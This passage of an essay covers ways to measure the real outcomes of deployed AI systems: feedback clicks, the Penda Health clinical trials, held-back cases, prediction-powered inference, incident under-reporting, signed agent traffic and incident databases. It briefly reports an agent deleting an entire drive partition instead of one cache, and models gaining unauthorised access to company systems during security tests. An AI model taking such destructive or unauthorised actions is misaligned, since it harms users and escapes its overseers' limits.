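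A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars meets more of these conditions than the public reports do. It compared the cars' crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers. The study needed Waymo's own mileage records, so some of the evidence came from a company with an interest in the result.

Lin and colleagues present an argument without new data, and they acknowledge that their scheme may not transfer fully to other fields. It will probably be harder to apply to refunds. A crash is itself an outcome that matters, so an accurate count of crashes gives a researcher most of what they need. But the retailer could correct its complaint figures for exposure, domain and capture and still not know how many refusals were wrong.

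More modest claims need less evidence. For example, one verified wrong refusal is enough to prove that the agent can misread a deadline, even if the complaint that led to it was unrepresentative.

### Decisions for which reactions are enough

Developers have good reasons to use reactions anyway. A click is easy to collect and arrives within seconds, whereas a bank dispute may take 45 days. When people use a chatbot for private problems, the developer may have no other signal from them. OpenAI also says that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

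A negative reaction can be informative even when silence isn't. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Users object to 12% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, so the developer gets 12 justified objections and 9 mistaken ones. An answer that draws an objection has a 57% chance of being wrong. An answer that draws none still has a 9% chance of being wrong, barely below the 10% error rate for all answers.

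Objections are therefore a good guide to which cases to examine first. They can also justify pausing an update. If thumbs-down clicks triple an hour after a release, the developer can restore the old version and investigate later, because a false alarm would only delay the update. For a joke or the tone of a greeting, users' enjoyment is much of the developer's goal, so ratings can reasonably decide between two versions.

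User reactions aren't enough to show that a system is safe, or to justify releasing a version that users like but experts distrust. They also leave out anyone who isn't a user. If a clerk uses an agent to answer customers and gives a thumbs-up to a refusal it drafted, the rating may mean only that the refusal was quick to send, and it doesn't show how the refusal affected the customer.

A user's reaction to an agent's action can come too late to help that user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how users may regain control only after an agent has begun or finished a consequential action. In one example, Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear a single project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

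## Measuring outcomes by trial, held-back cases and follow-up

A retailer can try to measure outcomes directly instead of relying on customers' reactions. It can randomly assign requests to the agent or to clerks, release the agent in stages, choose not to carry out some of the agent's decisions, or investigate a random sample of cases afterwards. These methods cost more than counting clicks, and no single one recovers every kind of missing outcome.

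| Method | What the retailer can learn | What it still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | How clerks would have done with similar requests, and whether the agent caused the difference | Whether a particular decision was right; outcomes that are late or in other organisations' records |
| Staged release | Whether the agent caused a change, if chance decides who gets it first | Outcomes that arrive after the next stage starts; rare harms |
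| Held-back cases | Outcomes that the agent's own decisions would have censored | Outcomes that are late or in other organisations' records |
| Follow-up of a random sample | Outcomes in other organisations' records, and late ones if the retailer waits | What would have happened without the agent; the outcomes of people who don't answer |

### Randomised trials with a deployer

Suppose the retailer randomly assigns 5,000 requests to the agent and 5,000 to clerks. A year later, 3,900 of the agent's customers (78%) and 4,000 of the clerks' customers (80%) have shopped there again. The difference is two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the retailer probably lost some customers by using the agent.

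A higher delivery charge or a rival's sale would have affected both groups alike, so neither explains the gap well. The clerks' customers also show roughly what would have happened without the agent. But the retailer had to wait a year for the result, and it still doesn't know which refusals were wrong. The developer couldn't have run this trial alone, because the retailer decides who handles each request and keeps the purchase records.

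Assigning individual cases at random can fail when the agent advises clerks instead of deciding, because a clerk may apply what she learns from its advice to her unassisted cases. The retailer would do better to randomise the clerks. It then needs more cases, because those handled by one clerk tend to resemble each other.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a 2025 trial of this kind by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends parts of the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice the clinician may ignore, and a red one for a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge a red mark before continuing, but still makes all the decisions.

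In each of 15 clinics, Penda gave a random half of the clinicians access to the tool. After some departures, 57 clinicians had access and 49 did not. The trial ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, but the researchers based their main results on visits from 1 March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. They excluded visits in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups. That left 20,589 visits with AI Consult and 18,990 without, or 39,579 in total (the paper's abstract gives 39,849).

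To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing that the study was about an AI tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as a clinically meaningful error. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures for the number of visits needed to avert one error.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Approximate error rate without and with it |
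|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% and 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% and 49% |

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than 39% in each group answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Unplanned return visits were about equally common in the two groups, at 6.0% and 6.2%.

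The tool reduced the errors that physicians found in the records, but the researchers couldn't show that patients recovered better. That may be because the study had too few patients to detect an effect of this size, as the researchers acknowledge. Nearly everyone who answered felt better within eight days anyway, which left little room for improvement.

Part of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. The reviewers saw only the records, and by the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. The reviewers also disagreed a lot about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between two reviewers of the same visit was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

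The physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while GPT-4.1's ratings of the records showed a 22% reduction. Korom and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians had been revising their notes in response to one language model, and a different one then graded those notes.

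Asking patients can give misleading results. Patients whose clinicians gave them inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the reviewers and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blind review limit how much this could have affected the results, but an independent trial would still be useful.

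### A second trial with better follow-up

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a largely separate team, ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients. *Nature Medicine* published the paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in June 2026. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

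The researchers counted a patient's treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14. They tried again every day if nobody answered, and lost touch with only 90 patients. Two physicians then independently reviewed each reported event.

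Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group's failure rate was higher before adjustment and lower after it, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group.

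Neither figure is clear evidence of an effect. But the records improved again, and expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used AI Consult. A developer that looked only at the records would have reported success in both trials.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. epocrates, a reference service for doctors, quotes the senior researcher, Bilal Mateen, as calling measurable patient benefit "much more challenging" than better clinical decisions.

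### Staged release

In a staged release, the retailer might give the agent 5% of requests in the first week, 25% in the second and all of them in the third. If it chooses the requests at random, the first two stages are small randomised trials, and the remaining requests serve as the comparison. Starting with shops that volunteer would make the comparison much weaker, because the keenest managers would go first.

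The main benefit is that a bad version harms fewer people before somebody stops it. In the first month, Penda found that AI Consult slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, which testing hadn't revealed. Engineers then rewrote part of the software to speed it up.

But stages usually last days, and many outcomes take longer to appear. If disputes arrive 45 days after a refusal, every customer will be dealing with the agent before the retailer can compare disputes from the first week. A stage with few customers will also probably miss a rare harm.

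Early results can also differ from later ones. In Penda's first month, clinicians with AI Consult made only 4% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues, a difference that could have been due to chance. The 13% reduction came after Penda had fixed the tool's speed and coached clinicians to act on the alerts. Penda might have abandoned the tool if it had judged it after a month.

### Held-back cases

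Trials and staged releases still leave refused claims uninspected. The retailer could pay a random 200 of the 4,000 refused requests and inspect the returned items. If 20 of the 200 claims turn out to be genuine, that suggests the agent wrongly refused about 10% of the 4,000 requests, give or take four points, or between about 230 and 570.

The information costs the retailer $10,800, because it paid $60 each to 180 customers it owed nothing. It owed the other 20 customers the money anyway. The estimate will still be wrong if some customers never send the kettle back, or if people hear that the retailer sometimes pays refused claims.

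A cheaper version is shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody sees its output. Penda used this for its control group, recording the alerts AI Consult would have shown. In the first weeks, clinicians in both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. From this, Penda learned that clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly not acting on them. After the coaching, the figure fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

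In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) held back the model-assisted care plan from treatment in every case. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a health worker wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, without using either plan. Later the physician rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

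The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the comments had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. Among the 450 patients whose ratings the researchers could analyse, the treating physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. When checked against laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, the revised plans did not identify significantly more of the patients who had these conditions.

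Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 of the patients judged that the revisions cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The treating physicians saw a reduction of only four points for the same patients, which could have been chance. Much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks. But the treating physicians had met the patients, while the notes left out anything the health worker had failed to notice.

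Shadow mode can't reveal the outcome of an action that nobody took. Nobody in Kano received treatment based on either plan, so the researchers had to rely on ratings and laboratory tests. If clerks decide while the refund agent runs silently, the retailer learns how often the two disagree, but it can tell which decision was right only in the cases it can check.

### Following up a random sample

The retailer can let all its decisions stand and investigate a random sample of them later. It phones the customers, asks for photographs and checks where the courier's van was at the time of the delivery scan. This can distinguish between the two customers in the earlier example whose logs were identical. It may also show whether a refusal was wrong, if the customer still has the cracked kettle. It won't show what a clerk would have done, or whether the agent caused a fall in sales.

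A clean result is easy to misread. Suppose staff follow up 300 refusals and find that all of them were correct. If the true rate of wrong refusals is p, the chance of 300 correct ones in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

A failure rate of 1% is therefore still possible, which would mean 40 wrong refusals among 4,000. Under the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n cases without a failure. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure.

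The rule also helps interpret the safety results from Kenya. In the second Penda trial, independent reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to AI Consult. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, such events could still happen to as many as about one patient in 1,600. Korom and colleagues also found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but they relied on 12 safety reports filed by staff. The rule doesn't apply to their 20,589 visits, because nobody checked each one for harm.

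### Correcting an automated judge

Following up a case may take a person an hour, whereas a language model can read 100,000 transcripts overnight. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of the same name for combining human follow-up with model predictions. The method starts with a model's predictions for a large set of cases and uses a small set of verified cases to correct the predictions' average error.

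Suppose an automated judge reads 100,000 of the agent's decisions and marks 3% as failures. Staff then find out what actually happened in a random 500 of them. The judge had flagged 15 of these, and all 15 were real failures. But staff also find 10 failures it missed, perhaps because the delivery scan was wrong. The true failure rate in the sample is 25 out of 500, or 5%.

Corrected rate = judge's rate in all cases + (true rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

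= 3% + (5% − 3%) = 5%

In this example the sample alone gives the same estimate, but adding the judge's verdicts narrows the margin of error. Let n = 500 be the number of verified cases and N = 100,000 the number of judged ones. The judge's error is 1 for each of the 10 missed failures and 0 for the other 490 cases, so the variance of the error is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291.

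Margin with the judge = 1.96 × √(0.0196/500 + 0.0291/100,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

Margin from the sample alone = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/500) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The corrected estimate is 5%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. Without the judge, staff would have to verify about 1,200 cases to get the same precision. The judge helps because it counts the obvious failures across all 100,000 cases, so whether the sample contains 12 or 18 of them has little effect on the estimate. The remaining sampling error comes mainly from estimating how many failures the judge missed.

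The method works even if the judge is inaccurate, but a bad judge makes the margin wider. If only 5 of its 15 flags were real and it missed 20 failures, the estimate would still be 5%, but the margin would be 2.1 points, wider than if the judge were ignored. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by using the data to set how much weight the predictions get. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compares the original method, prediction-powered inference, with an earlier correction in simulations. It finds that the confidence intervals from prediction-powered inference were reliable, whereas the earlier method needed very strong assumptions.

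In its basic form, the method has two requirements that a busy team could easily break. The verified cases must be a random sample of the cases the judge reads. The team also can't use the same 500 cases to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest.

### When customers don't answer

Suppose staff have to contact 1,250 randomly chosen customers to get 500 answers. Customers who gave up on the agent may be less likely to answer, so suppose the agent failed 5% of those who answered and 10% of the other 750. The true failure rate is then 8%, but the corrected estimate is still 5%, give or take 1.2 points.

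If the additional failures look like correct refusals in the logs, the judge will flag 3% of cases in both groups and miss the problem. Contacting more people in the same way would shrink the margin of error, to 0.4 points with 5,000 answers, but the estimate would still be wrong. Worst-case bounds, calculated without any assumptions about the customers who didn't answer, would put the failure rate in this sample anywhere from 2% to 62%.

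Staff would do better to choose 100 of the 750 silent customers at random and try much harder to reach them, for example by calling every day, as Agweyu and colleagues did, or by paying them for their time. They can also use evidence that doesn't require an answer, such as the courier's records.

### Very rare harms

For very rare harms, the standard formula can make the retailer far too confident. Suppose the judge flags 10 of the 100,000 cases, or 0.01%, and staff find no failures in their sample of 500. The judge made no errors in the sample, so its estimated error rate is zero and the formula gives a failure rate of 0.01%, plus or minus 0.006 percentage points. But by the rule of three, the judge could have missed failures in up to 0.6% of cases, or about 600 of the 100,000, compared with at most 16 failures by the formula.

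The formula relies on an approximation that works only if the sample contains a reasonable number of the judge's errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide versions that don't need it, but 500 cases give little information about a one-in-10,000 harm, whatever the method. The retailer could follow up more of the cases in which a serious harm is most likely, such as refusals of large claims, and give each of them less weight in the total. This helps only if the retailer has guessed correctly which kinds of cases those are.

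### Linking records across organisations

Some outcomes, such as bank disputes, are already on file, so no follow-up calls are needed. If the bank cooperates, the retailer can match its case numbers to the bank's payment references. But it will undercount failures if it treats unmatched cases as undisputed.

In their Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues matched all but 13 patients to their medical records. This was easier because one company ran all 16 clinics and used one record system. The linkage did not cover hospitals outside the network, so the researchers relied on patients to report those visits by phone.

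Organisations often keep their records in data silos, separate systems that others can't search. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that silos may limit monitoring after release. They suggest that developers track whether a system's behaviour drifts, while hospitals and other adopters check its safety in use. They describe monitoring patients' health outcomes as a long-term ideal and mention privacy, technical and organisational obstacles.

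The retailer may also not want its supplier to see how many customers it has treated badly. But for some purposes, the developer doesn't need the records. To correct its judge's estimate of a 3% failure rate, it needs only four numbers from the retailer's sample: 15 failures that the judge flagged, 10 that it missed, no false alarms and 475 correct decisions. The developer could send its verdicts by case number and the retailer could reply with these totals, so no customer's details would leave the retailer. But somebody would have to look at the cases to find out why the judge missed 10 failures.

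### When an experiment would be wrong or unlawful

Sending a refund request to an agent or a clerk at random is fairly easy to defend if the retailer considers both acceptable. Paying a few refused claims is also mostly harmless, although other refused customers might reasonably ask why they weren't chosen. Refusing customers whom the agent wanted to pay is much harder to justify, because the retailer would be withholding refunds from people with good claims in order to collect data. It could also break the law or its own returns policy if either entitled those customers to a refund.

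In Kano, the researchers kept the language model's advice out of patients' treatment for ethical reasons, so they couldn't observe how it would have affected the patients. Some of the companies that Leest and colleagues interviewed couldn't hold cases back because of regulation or business risk.

Withholding a system's output can also do harm. In Penda's control group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that called for a closer examination, but it was in shadow mode, so the clinician couldn't see them. Korom and colleagues judged that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen because of early technical problems.

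The patient with chest pain received the care that Penda's clinics normally provided, and when the trial began nobody knew whether AI Consult helped. These facts are the usual justification for a control group, though it weakens as evidence of a benefit builds up. They don't determine what to do about an urgent warning that the system has already produced. Penda could have had a doctor watch the hidden alerts and step in when a patient seemed to be in immediate danger. The control group would then have received better care than usual, and the trial would have understated the tool's benefit, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

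The two Penda studies also handled consent differently. For the first, an ethics committee accepted the clinics' general consent form because the research used routine data and patients received the care they would have had anyway. For the second, patients and clinicians gave written consent, and an independent safety board could recommend stopping the trial. Researchers had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours of learning of them.

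A refund trial hardly needs a safety board, but the retailer could still limit the risk by randomising only borderline requests, such as those that experienced clerks disagree about, so that no customer would lose a refund that was clearly due. But the results would apply only to borderline requests, and the agent might be making its worst mistakes on requests that look easy.

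## Incident reports from the people affected

People affected by an AI system often know things that its developer's records leave out. For example, a customer knows that her kettle arrived a week after its delivery scan, which the log can't show. If she tells the retailer, it can find the fault without running a trial or following up a random sample.

A person harmed by an AI system may well not tell anyone, so a developer can receive very few reports about a system that harms a lot of people.

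### From a harm to a report

A harm produces a useful report only if someone notices it, attributes it to the system and reports it, and the report then reaches a team that can act on it. Suppose the chances of these four steps are 50%, 40%, 20% and 50%, each among the cases that got through the step before. These figures are only illustrative. Out of 1,000 harms, the developer would hear about:

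1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20

| Step | How it can fail for a refused customer | Chance | Cases left | Final reports if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She assumes the agent counted the days correctly | 50% | 500 | 40 |
| Attributing | She blames the courier, or doesn't know that an AI agent made the decision | 40% | 200 | 50 |
| Reporting | She doubts that anyone will read her complaint | 20% | 40 | 100 |
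| Reaching the right team | The help desk files it under "delivery problems" | 50% | 20 | 40 |

An easier reporting form helps only customers who know that the agent wronged them. Even if everyone who blamed the system reported it, the developer would hear about only 100 of the 1,000 harms. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents don't help with the rest, since a developer can't report what it doesn't know about.

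A developer that knew all four chances could estimate the number of harms by dividing the 20 reports by the chances' product, 2%, to get 1,000. But because the chances are multiplied together, small errors in them can change the estimate a lot. It would fall to about 370 if each chance were ten percentage points higher, and rise to about 4,200 if each were ten points lower.

### Under-reporting in medicine

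To measure how much goes unreported, researchers need a second, more thorough way of finding the same harms. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that used intensive data collection to find harmful reactions to medicines, and calculated what share had gone unreported. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, gives the result as "as high as 94%". It also mentions rates above 95%, so 94% is probably a typical figure, not the maximum. If only 6% of reactions are reported, 60 reports could mean 1,000 reactions.

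Doctors don't reliably report severe reactions either. The later review cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of the episodes. But at one Australian centre, reports had been made for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Estimating total cases from reports would mean multiplying by 25 at the first rate and by about 1.4 at the second, so an AI developer can't simply use a multiplier from medicine.

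The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) helps to show where incident reporting fails. The office, which oversees the US health department's programmes, randomly sampled 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians examined those that suggested harm. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The office then asked the hospitals whether their staff had reported each event, and got answers about 293.

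Staff had reported 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. They had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. Hospital administrators thought staff had not seen most of the unreported events (62% of all events) as something to report, for example because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but had not reported in these cases.

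Staff were far more likely to report some kinds of harm than others. They reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall is sudden and visible, while an infection develops over days. A hospital that relied on these reports might spend its money on preventing falls and neglect infections. An AI developer could make the same mistake if users report rude answers but not subtly wrong ones.

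Staff entered 11 of the 40 reports in a single department's system, such as a log of skin wounds, and the hospital's central safety staff mostly learned about them later from summaries. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events and changed a policy or practice after five.

The true reporting rate may have been somewhat higher than 14%. The office asked its questions two years after the events, and hospitals may have lost some reports or withheld them for fear of liability. But the rate may also have been lower, because the physicians could find only harms that left a trace in the medical records.

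None of the 34 hospitals with a reported event kept a list of the events that staff had to report. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that federal agencies create one. A retailer could similarly tell its help desk to pass on every complaint in which a customer disputes a date the agent used.

Encouraging people to report does little good if they haven't noticed a problem. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed health professionals, and 43 of the 55 who had never reported a suspected drug reaction said they would have done so if they had recognised one. Some may have had no patients with a reaction, but others probably missed one. A retailer's customers know much less about refund policies than nurses know about medicine, so they may miss even more problems. However, they have a stronger motive to complain because the money is theirs.

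### Why pilots report their own mistakes

People who work with a system can often see a fault before it hurts anyone, but reporting it may mean admitting their own mistake. US aviation has worked on this problem for 50 years.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

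In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up an incident reporting programme and promised not to punish most people who reported promptly. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, many people in aviation still had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

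NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence, so people have less to fear when they report to it. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA also bars the reporting system's analysts and managers from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline, though active pilots may work for the system.

NASA protects reporters' identities by not keeping them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, removes other identifying information and destroys the original report. However, NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

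The FAA also offers limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule if it learns of the violation some other way, but under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
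- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

The ten-day limit gives pilots a reason to report before they know whether anyone else noticed. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. One alert in 2023 concerned two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. A single report can be enough to get a fault like that fixed, even if many other pilots noticed it and didn't report it.

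But 2.3 million reports still can't show how often something goes wrong. The FAA advises against using them to estimate trends or the frequency of different events. NASA doesn't verify most of the reports, some groups have stronger motives to report than others, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

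NASA received 107,879 incident reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The drop was surely due more to the pandemic, which grounded much of the world's air traffic, than to safer flying. To calculate the rate of incidents from these reports, NASA would need to know how many flights there were and what share of each kind of event people reported.

A smaller programme had a similar problem in 2025. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell steadily from 210 in January to 146 in June, and regulatory violations fell from six to none, according to the aviation trade publication AIN (2025). The foundation suggested that winter weather might have raised the earlier figures or that safety might have improved, but warned that employees might have been reporting less. AIN thought this could be the more likely explanation, because other reporting programmes were still receiving plenty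 of reports.

NASA also tried to measure event rates with a survey of pilots called NAOMS. The researchers chose pilots from the FAA's database of certificate holders instead of waiting for volunteers, and aimed for 8,000 completed surveys in the airline part, according to the National Academies. They asked about hours flown as well as events, so in principle they could calculate rates. But a National Academies committee found that a substantial share of the event counts were implausibly large, as were many of the reported numbers of flights and hours. Many pilots also seemed to have rounded their answers because they couldn't remember exact numbers. The committee thought that asking pilots to consult their logbooks would have helped.

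The aviation model would probably suit people who work for AI developers and deployers, but it would do much less for customers. For example, immunity would give an engineer who had set the refund agent to count from the wrong date a reason to admit the mistake quickly. A customer who was refused a refund has no violation to confess, so immunity is no use to her, and if the retailer doesn't know who she is, it can't pay her the $60.

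### Whose agent was it?

An AI agent that acts on the open web can harm people who have no connection with its developer or its user. Unlike a customer refused by a shop, these people may not know where to complain. Suppose somebody's agent keeps reserving tables at a small restaurant and never cancels them. The owner's website records show automated requests from a cloud company's computers, but thousands of businesses may rent computers from that company, so the owner doesn't know whom to tell.

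Web requests usually include a short text that names the software making them. This text could identify an agent, but anyone can write anything there. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a way for the restaurant's website to verify who sent a request. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret, and publishes the other at a standard web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. Nobody can produce a valid signature in the operator's name without the secret key.

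An attacker could still try to copy a signature from one request and attach it to another. An earlier draft, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), therefore requires the signature to cover the site's name or the full web address, and its own creation and expiry times. A signature copied from a request to the restaurant would then fail at a bank's website, or at the restaurant's site after the signature expired.

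specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted the new draft in September 2026. It was not yet a finished standard, but some companies were already using it. The *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, a company that sells website analysis, reports that OpenAI signs its agents' requests and that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore does so by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which carry traffic for many websites, verify signatures. Lumar still describes the practice as "niche on the open web".

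An agent's valid signature identifies whoever holds the key, which may be the company that hosts the agent rather than the developer that built the model or the user who made the request. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the signature out. People affected by an agent also need somewhere to complain. The operator could publish a contact address next to its keys, but it would have to pay somebody to read the messages.

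Identifying agents can also reduce their users' privacy. If all of a developer's agents share one key, the signature reveals little about any particular user, but the developer may not be able to tell which of millions of sessions the restaurant is complaining about. A permanent number for each agent would solve that problem, but it would also let websites recognise the same person's agent on every visit and combine their records of, for example, her medical searches and shopping.

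A reasonable compromise would be to give each session a new random number that only the developer can link to an account. The person complaining would quote the number in the complaint. The developer would have to keep the link for as long as complaints might arrive, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise of zero data retention.

### Databases built from the news

Several public databases collect AI incidents from many developers. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes three well-known ones.

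| Database | Where the entries come from | What it includes | When a wrongly refused refund would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from outside, typically about events in the news | Separate events connected with any AI system in use | If somebody submitted it, most likely after press coverage |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles from around the world, which software collects | Events that the monitor classes as an incident, if harm occurred, or a hazard, if it could have | If a news outlet reported it |
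| MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same incidents, with added risk categories | If it was already in the AI Incident Database |

*Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, an entry in the OECD's monitor, has an AI-written summary and classification. According to the entry, the event counts as an incident because the models' unauthorised access directly harmed property. The monitor could list it only after Anthropic had reviewed its own records and disclosed what it found, and journalists had written about it.

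These databases depend on news coverage, which affects what they can show. A death linked to a famous chatbot will attract reporters, but 400 customers losing $60 each probably won't. If entries double in a year, the cause could be more harm, more use of AI or more journalists covering the subject. Dai and colleagues point out that the databases support little more than counts of news events by type and severity. Many of the events also reveal little about how a system behaves. For example, one entry concerned the New Orleans police using facial recognition software despite a ban. The complaint was about the use itself, not a particular mistake by the software.

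Developers can still learn from the databases about kinds of failure they hadn't thought of, which is useful when companies share so little. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance on monitoring incidents.

### Adding up small reports

A single customer who says that the agent got her delivery date wrong may be mistaken, but twenty such complaints about the same courier probably indicate a fault. Dai and colleagues propose finding such patterns through aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and takes action if they reveal certain problems. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity or government agency.

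Collecting incident reports from people affected by AI is more like the US system for reporting harmful effects of vaccines than like a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to find faults and usually deals with each one separately. Vaccine officials compare the number of reports of a condition with the number they would normally expect, and investigate if it is unusually high. They noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination this way. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

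Suppose the retailer's 20 reports include nine about parcels from one courier, which delivers only a tenth of all parcels. If the courier made no difference, about two of the 20 reports would involve it, and the chance of nine or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. The retailer should check that courier's delivery scans, and may find the driver who scans parcels at the depot. The pattern isn't proof, because the courier's customers might just be readier to complain. It also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

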